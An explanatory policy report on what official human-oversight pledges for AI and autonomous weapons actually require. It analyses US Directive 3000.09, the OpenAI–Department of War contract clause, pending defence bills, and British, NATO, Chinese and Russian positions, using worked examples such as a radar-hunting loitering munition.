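# What official human-oversight pledges commit governments and firms to

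## What is a human-oversight pledge, and what makes one binding?

A human-oversight pledge is an official statement by a government or firm that a person will control, supervise, approve or be able to stop an AI system. Officials and executives have made such pledges about missiles, nuclear command, chatbots, and software that helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit. The pledges tend to use similar wording but vary greatly in what they oblige anyone to do.

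One American pledge about weapons is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order numbered 3000.09. It requires engineers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Another is a clause in a contract between the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the clause bars the military from using the company's AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

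Both the directive and the contract clause guarantee less human control than a quick reading suggests. The directive is the Department's order to itself, and the Department can rewrite it. The contract clause is a promise to an outside company, which sounds firmer, but it applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Department is one source of such rules. It isn't clear that the directive is such a rule. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, reads the directive's phrase "human judgment" as a human decision about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, after which the weapon can operate by itself.

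### The forms a pledge can take

Most human-oversight pledges take one of seven forms. The table gives the usual position for each, but some statutes and contracts differ.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's remark | The speaker or a successor, at any time | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Political declaration | Each state, for itself | Nobody in law; other governments can protest | Diplomatic criticism |
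| Internal directive | The issuing official or a superior | The chain of command; auditors can report | Discipline or a corrective order, if superiors choose; a critical audit |
| Statute | The legislature | Courts and regulators; affected people, where the law gives them a claim | Court orders, fines or damages, as the statute provides |
| Company principle | The company | Rarely anyone outside; a consumer regulator, if the claim misled customers | Bad press, occasionally a deception case |
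| Usage policy | The company | The company, against its customers | Loss of access |
| Contract clause | Both parties together | Either party; outsiders rarely | Termination, damages or renegotiation |

Directive 3000.09 illustrates how easily an organisation can revise a promise to itself. A deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, which cancelled one from 2012. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum also rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum, and under its final clause it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government.

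Outsiders can still check whether a pledge is being kept and raise objections. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October report by congressional auditors, who found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. Such an audit produces findings and recommendations, but the auditors cannot stop a program. Legislators can also send letters, but a letter does not oblige anyone to change a policy. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defense secretary how the Department would limit the risks if the revised directive shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

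With a statute, Congress would set the wording instead of the Department. In July 2026 three members of the House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own provisions in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them as stressing human judgment while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. A binding law can still be loosely worded. The House bill joins its three standards with "or", so on a plain reading oversight, the loosest of them, would be enough. The bill also includes a far more concrete duty, which would require commanders,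 for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source that is not AI.

A treaty is the closest equivalent to a statute between governments. States had not agreed on one for autonomous weapons when a round of talks ended in Geneva in March 2026. Several wanted binding language on human judgment and control, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the delegations' views diverged sharply.

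A company's stated principle can differ from what its contract says. OpenAI's announcement of its military deal, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, includes this red line: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". That sentence is unconditional, but the contract clause further down the announcement, which is what the Department agreed to, includes a condition. People also disagree about whether that condition could change. OpenAI holds that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it appears not to. If they are right, the Department could weaken the promise by loosening its own policy, without amending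 the contract.

Unlike the other forms, a usage policy is written by the company but must be obeyed by the customer. The company can enforce it by cutting the customer off. NSPM-11 is meant to remove that sanction from national security work. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A firm that insists on its own limits may also lose the customer. In February 2026, in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons among other things, the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The defense secretary then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research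 Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

Any pledge has to describe what the human does, usually with one of three stock phrases. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, the system chooses and acts without further human involvement once someone has switched it on.

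The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) pairs these phrases with the categories in Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets but lets an operator halt it, has a human on the loop. A fully autonomous weapon has the human out of the loop.

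Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats the match as only approximate, and the directive's definitions support this. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch. A person chooses the target, and the crew relies on tactics to keep other objects out of the missile's view when its seeker turns on. The human approval comes before the flight, and the definition does not require anyone to be able to call the missile back.

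The same machine can also move between categories. Anduril, a defence manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. So a drone capable of full autonomy reportedly runs with a human in the loop, by design and by operating procedure. A military could change the drone's category by changing that procedure, and a pledge about "autonomous weapons" might or might not cover it.

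A more basic complaint is that the word "loop" has two meanings. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1978 drawing of a remotely operated undersea vehicle, possibly one of the earliest to show a control loop. Sensor readings flow to a controller, instructions flow back to the motors, and a human in the circuit can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. But when a colleague keeps you "in the loop", you receive information and normally aren't expected to do anything. A duty officer whose signature releases an automated decision is in a control loop, while one who only gets a copy of every decision is in an informational loop. A press release could accurately describe both as a human in the loop. "On the loop" is weaker still, since Wilson and colleagues take it to mean that a human could intervene but is not required to, which would include someone who watches a screen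 for a year and touches nothing.

They call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Writers and vendors mention a human to present a system in the best light, and leave out its possible downsides. They also see a legal incentive, because some rights in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A firm that can point to a human somewhere in the process may not have to honor those rights. Wilson and colleagues also cite the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm.

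The paper makes an argument about language and doesn't count how often firms or agencies do this. It argues that the metaphor fails because decision systems have no return path from the human to the machine, but a weapon with an abort button does have one. The criticism seems strongest for software that scores people for loans or benefits, where the human in the loop may be little more than a name on a form. For both kinds of system, the paper advises readers to ask what effect the human has on the outcome and what evidence there is for it, and experiments on human overseers give some reason to do so.

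Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they need to reduce its risks. The overseer must understand enough to recognise trouble and have enough control to act on it. Giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, where someone can stop a single output, from oversight of the system as a whole, where developers look at results over days or weeks and retrain it. Both count as oversight, so an agency that has promised only "human oversight" could keep its word by reviewing last month's totals, which would not help someone whose case had already gone wrong.

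### Seven questions for reading a pledge

A reader needs to ask seven questions to understand a pledge fully, including what form it takes and what role it gives the human. The answers for the American weapons rules suggest how much can depend on each question.

1. *Whom does it bind?* Directive 3000.09 covers the Defense Department alone. The CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, is outside it, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out, and so are law enforcement and border control.
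2. *Which systems does it cover?* The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system.
3. *Which acts?* The directive's central sentence is about how engineers design a weapon. The House bill is about lethal use.
4. *What must the human do?* The possibilities run from receiving information, through watching and being able to stop the system, to approving each action or choosing each target.
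5. *What exceptions apply?* Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". The House bill exempts missile defense.
6. *What record does anyone keep?* When a weapon does not need senior review, the directive calls for a document recording that determination. It concerns the weapon and its intended use, so an investigator could not learn from it what an operator did on a given day.
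7. *Who can enforce it?* This depends mostly on the form.

Suppose a government department announces, "The Ministry of Housing will keep a human in the loop for all important AI decisions, except in urgent cases." The pledge binds only the Ministry, so a city council or contractor that runs the waiting list has promised nothing. "AI decisions" probably covers a machine-learning model that ranks applicants but probably not an old points formula in a spreadsheet, even if both put the same family at the bottom. Arguably, a ranking isn't a decision at all when an official signs the letter. The pledge also covers only "important" decisions, and the Ministry decides which those are. An eviction surely counts, but perhaps not a flag that sends someone's file to the fraud team.

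The pledge looks strong on the human's task, because under the usual definition nothing should happen until someone approves it. But a Ministry that only emailed its caseworkers a daily list of automated refusals might also claim the phrase, in the informational sense. Even a real approval step leaves open how long the caseworker has, what she sees besides the score, and whether she can overrule it without going to a manager. The pledge doesn't define "urgent" or specify who decides that a case is urgent, which matters because most cases could qualify in a housing shortage. The Ministry also has not promised to record who approved what, or how often caseworkers rejected the system's output, so a tenant who doubted the promise would have few records to request.

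Who can enforce the sentence depends on where it appears. In a minister's speech, it gives the tenant nothing to rely on. In the staff handbook, it gives a manager grounds to discipline a caseworker who skipped the approval. In the contract with the software supplier, it might let the Ministry refuse payment for a product that bypasses the caseworker, but the tenant is not a party to that contract. In a housing statute with a right of appeal, it could let the tenant ask a tribunal to set the decision aside, and the tribunal would then have to decide what "important", "urgent" and "in the loop" mean.

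## Does US policy require a human to approve each attack?

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense order on weapons with autonomous functions, does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department may build and use weapons that choose their own targets, provided that it tests them and designs them to allow human judgment. Some of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before use, but the officials approve a type of weapon for a type of mission, not each strike.

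### What the directive requires of a weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". It sets out how the Department can approve such weapons, so it does not require an operator to approve every target.

The sentence about "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a loose requirement, because it is a rule for designers about what the weapon must make possible. The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding" but not "appropriate", and Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. The directive leaves a commander free to use the rules of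 engagement to demand approval of every strike in a particular operation, and operators would then have to comply.

The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to search one valley for forty minutes shouldn't move into the next valley or keep searching for two hours. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the Department's ethical principles, which include an ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. That principle lets people stop a weapon but doesn't require anyone to approve what it does before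 then.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its glossary defines these mainly by what commanders and operators meant to hit. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy any enemy armoured vehicle in a certain area, and it destroys one that nobody on the commander's side knew about, the engagement counts as intended under the directive, although no person chose that vehicle. The Department has to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive does not demand the lowest possible risk.

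The testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Department buys them. Testers must check the hardware and software, then run realistic trials against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must look for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody anticipated, and test repeatedly for weaknesses to cyberattack. If a weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After later software changes, they must test again to make sure that critical safety features still work.

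These rules demand reliability, but a weapon could pass every test without anyone approving any of its targets. The rules also depend on having enough testers, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed a two-thirds cut for the office that oversees operational testing.

### The senior review and its exceptions

A weapon that needs senior review must get approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. It needs approval again before fielding, this time from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so labelling a weapon experimental doesn't exempt it from review.

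At the development stage, the officials must verify from designs and plans that the weapon will allow for appropriate human judgment, that it will keep to the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that trials have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow for that judgment. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their review.

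The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system";
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect a staffed base, or a crewed vehicle or ship, from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (broadly, military equipment);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous craft on operations, again firing only at materiel;
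- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include a jammer.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the design and testing rules, pass a legal review and go through the ordinary approval process for buying weapons.

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for the urgent-need waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. As the directive is worded, a waiver lifts only the senior review, and the design and testing duties still apply. But senior officials use the review to verify that a weapon allows for human judgment, so a waiver removes the main check on that requirement.

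### Three weapons

Suppose a pilot picks out an enemy tank and fires a missile that homes in on it. The directive covers this missile because it guides itself, but wouldn't apply if the pilot had to steer it manually, for example with a laser. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target. The programme office then has to establish whether the missile has any mode intended to let it choose targets by itself. If it has none, the missile needs no senior review, and the office records that finding before development and again before fielding.

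A person has chosen the target in this case, though not always the exact object the missile hits. The pilot may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the missile pick one. But a model of tank is not a specific group under the directive, so a missile fired into a valley to find any tank of that model would be working as an autonomous weapon. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in that way without specific approval.

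The next case is a gun on a crewed warship that detects incoming missiles by radar and opens fire by itself, while a sailor watches and can halt it. The gun is autonomous because it selects and engages targets without further input. It is also operator-supervised, as long as the sailor can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because the gun is supervised, its targets are materiel, and it is defending a crewed ship against a sudden attack, it needs no senior review, and no one has to approve each shot.

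Small changes to the gun's use would alter that result. The gun would need review if the navy wanted it to fire at swimmers, because they are not materiel, or to attack a harbour, because that isn't local defence. If the ship had no crew, the exemption for protecting autonomous craft could apply instead. The directive takes its definition of materiel from the Department's dictionary and has no rule of its own for a target like a speedboat with people aboard.

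Finally, suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search an area for an hour and destroy any vehicle that matches a set of images. Nobody chooses the particular vehicle, so the drone is autonomous. No exemption applies. The drone uses lethal force, and adding an operator who could call off an attack would not exempt it, because hunting vehicles isn't local defence. It therefore needs both approvals. The officials would have to examine, for instance, how it tells a missile truck from a school bus and what it does if it runs out of time.

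Once the officials approve the drone, the commander can send it out, and it can attack without a human approving each attack. Humans have already chosen the area, time and kind of target. If engineers later retrained the drone to find boats, or the army moved it from desert to city, it would need new approvals only if the change differed "substantially" from what the officials had approved. A working group of Department officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when someone asks.

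The manufacturer could add a radio link so that an operator chose each vehicle to attack. With a human in the loop, the drone could skip the review if it had no autonomous mode. But the exemption depends on how the Department intends to use the drone. On a plain reading, a drone with software that could select and attack targets on its own might still qualify if the Department intended operators to choose every target. A later decision to let it choose its own targets would require approval, even if the drone itself hardly changed.

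### What falls outside the directive

The directive excludes unguided bombs and shells, manually guided munitions, and unexploded ordnance, as well as the cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms mentioned earlier. It therefore does not cover an unarmed drone that finds a target for someone else to attack.

Decision-support software recommends targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. The directive has no category with that name, but it lists finding, tracking and prioritising targets among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. So a program that ranks targets inside a missile system falls under the directive, while a similar program on a headquarters server probably doesn't, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. If the headquarters program listed eighty buildings, an officer approved the list, and aircraft dropped unguided bombs on the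 buildings, the directive might not apply to any part of that attack, although the law of war would.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this boundary is out of date. It says the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If the Department adopted that view, much more software would need testing under the directive. The directive would still not cover other agencies, such as the CIA.

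### Is "appropriate" flexible or empty?

A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This is a serious argument. If a dozen missiles arrive within seconds, a sailor who has to approve every shot from a warship's gun may lose the ship. A commander who sends a drone to look for trucks may have much more time to decide.

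The officials who reissued the directive in 2023 presented it as a clarification, not a new restriction. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible, said that the aim was to clarify the language and that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Garamone (2023), in the Department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the core of the policy had not changed. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits in it. They valued the new flowchart and working group, which made the approval process easier to follow.

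Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, was more critical and thought the new version seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Both descriptions could be true. The law and security publication Lawfare wrote that the old directive's lack of clarity had complicated the development of new weapons. A clearer process would help developers who had been unsure what the rules required, and would probably help them get more weapons approved.

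The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to "a human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". This change doesn't let software fill the role, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic have long campaigned for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over weapons. Under that standard, a person must understand and be able to direct a weapon's effects, which is more than the directive demands. Later events don't support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Department memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Liang describes the memo as requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and as implying that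 the Department would reassess earlier restraints. The president's June order to update the directive would have been odd if its central rule had already been removed. Gallego, writing to the defense secretary a week later, also treated it as the core policy.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The warship's gun doesn't need such approval, and neither would the drone once officials had cleared it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". That is true only in the much weaker sense that some person decides to use the weapon.

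The officials have a good argument against one approval rule for all weapons, but it doesn't show that the Department needs a standard with no fixed minimum for any weapon. The directive already separates defensive guns from weapons that search for targets, and attacks on equipment from attacks on people. The Department could use those categories to set minimums. For example, it could require a person to approve any attack on people outside local defence, and still let the ship's gun fire by itself. This rule would have drawbacks, particularly when an enemy jams the radio link to a drone.

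### The 2026 rewrite and the defence bill

The Department's 90 days to update the directive ended on September 3. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that final week, noted that the administration wanted to preserve the chain of command while adopting AI faster. It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, but a newer one may exist.

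The president's order left plenty of room to weaken or tighten the rules. Senator Gallego's office published some of the questions he wanted answered by June 26, including how the update would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Just Security called for tighter definitions that would still apply to new kinds of platforms and target groups.

Congress requires the Department to report some of what it does. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 appears to add notice of waivers. The reports go to committees, so they help legislators more than the public. To block a change or a waiver, Congress would still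 have to pass a law.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the directive's review process into law in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to Liang, the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's part as an effort to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But being responsible for an attack is different from approving it, since a commander can be responsible for a strike on a vehicle she never saw.

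The draft is more specific than the directive about what a weapon must have. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. The Department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and maintain a repository of failures and near misses. Those records would give an investigator much more evidence than the directive's paperwork. Even so, the draft describes a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each attack. Its ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon comes closest to requiring a person's decision for a particular act.

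One bill in the U.S. Congress would require the Department to ensure that operators can supervise a weapon "when appropriate given system design", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could defeat that duty by designing a weapon that is hard to supervise. Another bill would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. The directive's definition uses "select and engage", so a weapon must do both. Under the bill's wording, a weapon that only identified targets and left the firing to a person could count as autonomous.

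The House Armed Services Committee's version, also from June, would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the answers to the Pentagon. On July 14, the U.S. Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but needed 60 votes to proceed.

A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8 and appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. Its sections on buying and developing weapons include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships. None of the headings in those sections refers to Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. The Senate committee's rules could be elsewhere in the bill,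 so it is not yet clear whether negotiators kept them.

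## What have other governments promised about autonomous weapons?

Most of the pledges other governments have made about autonomous weapons don't require a person to approve each attack either. They differ on whether someone must be able to stop a weapon after launch, whether limits on area and time are enough, and which weapons count as autonomous.

A loitering munition is a useful example for comparing these promises. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle while it searches for a target. Suppose an officer launches one for two hours and confines it to an area twenty kilometres across. When it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy air-defence radars, it dives at the source. The officer has chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, works in much the same way. Directive 3000.09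 would treat such a munition as autonomous, and a new one would normally need senior review.

### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, states that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". According to the paper, this could mean a person supervising in real time, or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand. So the officer has arguably met this requirement by setting an area, a time limit and a target library, even if she can't contact the munition after launch.

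The ministry also opposes systems that would operate without such involvement "throughout their lifecycle". A weapon's lifecycle includes design, testing and legal review, so people can be involved for years and still have no role in the last two hours. British diplomats took a similar position at UN talks in September 2026. They called human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls a military may need, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate.

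The ministry applies its policy through Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024. Defence organisations must name a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems and refer serious ones upwards. An auditor could check compliance with these rules much more easily than with a phrase like "context-appropriate". But the rules cover project management and set no general minimum for what the user of a weapon must do, so a team could follow them all and still deliver the radar-hunting munition.

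Britain used to make a promise that sounded stronger but ruled out almost nothing that a manufacturer could build. For years ministers said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Military doctrine at the time defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could then do. The munition would not have counted, because it only matches signals to a library. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from other governments' definitions. Another Lords committee, in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), asked for a new working definition, but the government declined to adopt one. The 2022 phrase about weapons that identify, select and attack targets now serves as a rough substitute.

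NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised their strategy in 2024. The responsibility principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. The governability principle calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to take steps, such as switching a system off, when it behaves in unintended ways. The munition would meet this principle if it had a radio link, because someone could then switch it off if it began chasing the wrong signals. If it had no link, its manufacturer might argue that it destroys itself when its time runs out, and the words "such as" leave room for that argument. Each member judges its own weapons, so allies could reach different answers.

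### China and Russia

China has proposed an unusually narrow description of the weapons it considers unacceptable. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it gave them five characteristics:

- a payload that can kill;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way for anyone to end the task once it has started;
- killing regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets;
- learning from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expect.

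Outside analysts generally take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. If so, a manufacturer could keep a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch or making it even slightly selective. The radar-hunting munition can kill and acts on its own, but it attacks only radars and does not learn, so it would not count as unacceptable.

The munition isn't necessarily acceptable either. The same paper describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This standard is stricter than the British formula, and the munition would meet it only with a radio link. Without one, it falls between the acceptable and unacceptable categories, and the paper has no rule for such weapons. China's support for a ban has concerned the unacceptable category. In 2018 its diplomats said they would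 back a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, but it wants each state to decide what form the control takes. Its delegate repeated this at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 and said there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russian working papers also define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition is arguably ordnance, which would put it outside the definition. Even if the definition covered it, Russia could decide that setting a time limit was enough control. This position seems to leave Russia free to use any weapon that existing law allows.

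### "Meaningful human control"

Many states and most campaigners want a rule based on "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. The group used the word "meaningful" to start a discussion about what control requires. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in some sense, but few people would consider that enough.

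Researchers have since proposed several lists of what human control requires. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for a user with accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the intended result. They also wanted a person able to judge and intervene in time, and someone accountable afterwards. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's policy office for autonomous weapons, and Paul Scharre had proposed a looser list in 2015. They asked for an informed and conscious decision, enough information to know that the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a trained operator, but did not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch.

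In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of human control. They argued that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and that investigators must be able to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. A person could have this kind of control without touching the machine.

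The munition would probably pass Horowitz and Scharre's test if the officer had good intelligence about the area. It would be unlikely to pass Roff and Moyes's without a radio link, because the officer's information goes out of date during the flight. At launch she may know that every matching radar in the area belongs to one isolated battery. Ninety minutes later, a crew could have parked a mobile radar beside a clinic, and she would have no way to call off the strike. Article 36's original phrase doesn't settle the matter, because she controlled the whole two-hour mission but not each dive, and "individual attacks" could mean either.

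The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed more concrete rules. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose trigger or target profile is a person. It would allow the others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC reasons that a bus carrying soldiers may go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes, while a tank is much less likely to change use.

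So even this proposal, one of the stricter ones, could permit the radar-hunting munition, because it targets radar signals rather than people. A strike might still kill the radar's crew. The munition's target library would have to exclude radars that are military only by use, such as an airport radar that an army has borrowed, because the ICRC's rule would put them off limits.

Armies already apply standards that require judgment, such as "proportionality", so the usual objection to "meaningful human control", that nobody has agreed on what it means, doesn't seem decisive. Horowitz and Scharre raised a more difficult problem. A strict version would condemn weapons that few people think of as autonomous. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had little idea where their bombs would land. A test loose enough to permit older weapons may also permit many new ones.

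The US government raised another objection in a 2018 white paper, arguing that what matters is whether a weapon carries out the commander's intentions, and that automatic guidance can do this better than manual control. This is a good reason not to demand constant steering, but it is less persuasive for the munition beside the clinic, where the machine does what the officer asked even though she would no longer want it to.

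Any rule that requires intervention also faces the problem of speed, which Singapore raised at the September talks with the example of air defence. That example doesn't show that the radar hunt's operator needs no way to stop it, because the hunt lasts two hours. Legal researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals neglect how to hold anyone to account when human control is missing, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026).

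### The Political Declaration and the summits

Governments have found it easier to agree on declarations than on a treaty. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first of three summits on responsible military AI. It issued a revised text that November.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it asks of humans |
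|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | To remain responsible and accountable for decisions |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US and the UK | China and Russia | To keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the US | China and Russia | To maintain "appropriate human involvement" |
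| Declaration of the A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including the UK, France, Germany and Ukraine | The US and China | To accept responsibility for AI-powered weapons and keep chains of command clear |

None of these texts is legally binding, and none would forbid the munition. The officer belongs to a chain of command, and her superiors can hold her responsible for the launch. The Political Declaration contains more specific commitments to have senior officials oversee weapons with serious consequences, test systems throughout their lives, and put safeguards in place against failures. It mentions switching off a misbehaving system only as an example of a safeguard, so a munition that could not be recalled might still comply.

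The Seoul text goes slightly further by mentioning human judgment and control over the use of force. But it calls only for "appropriate" measures relating to them, and each government decides what is appropriate.

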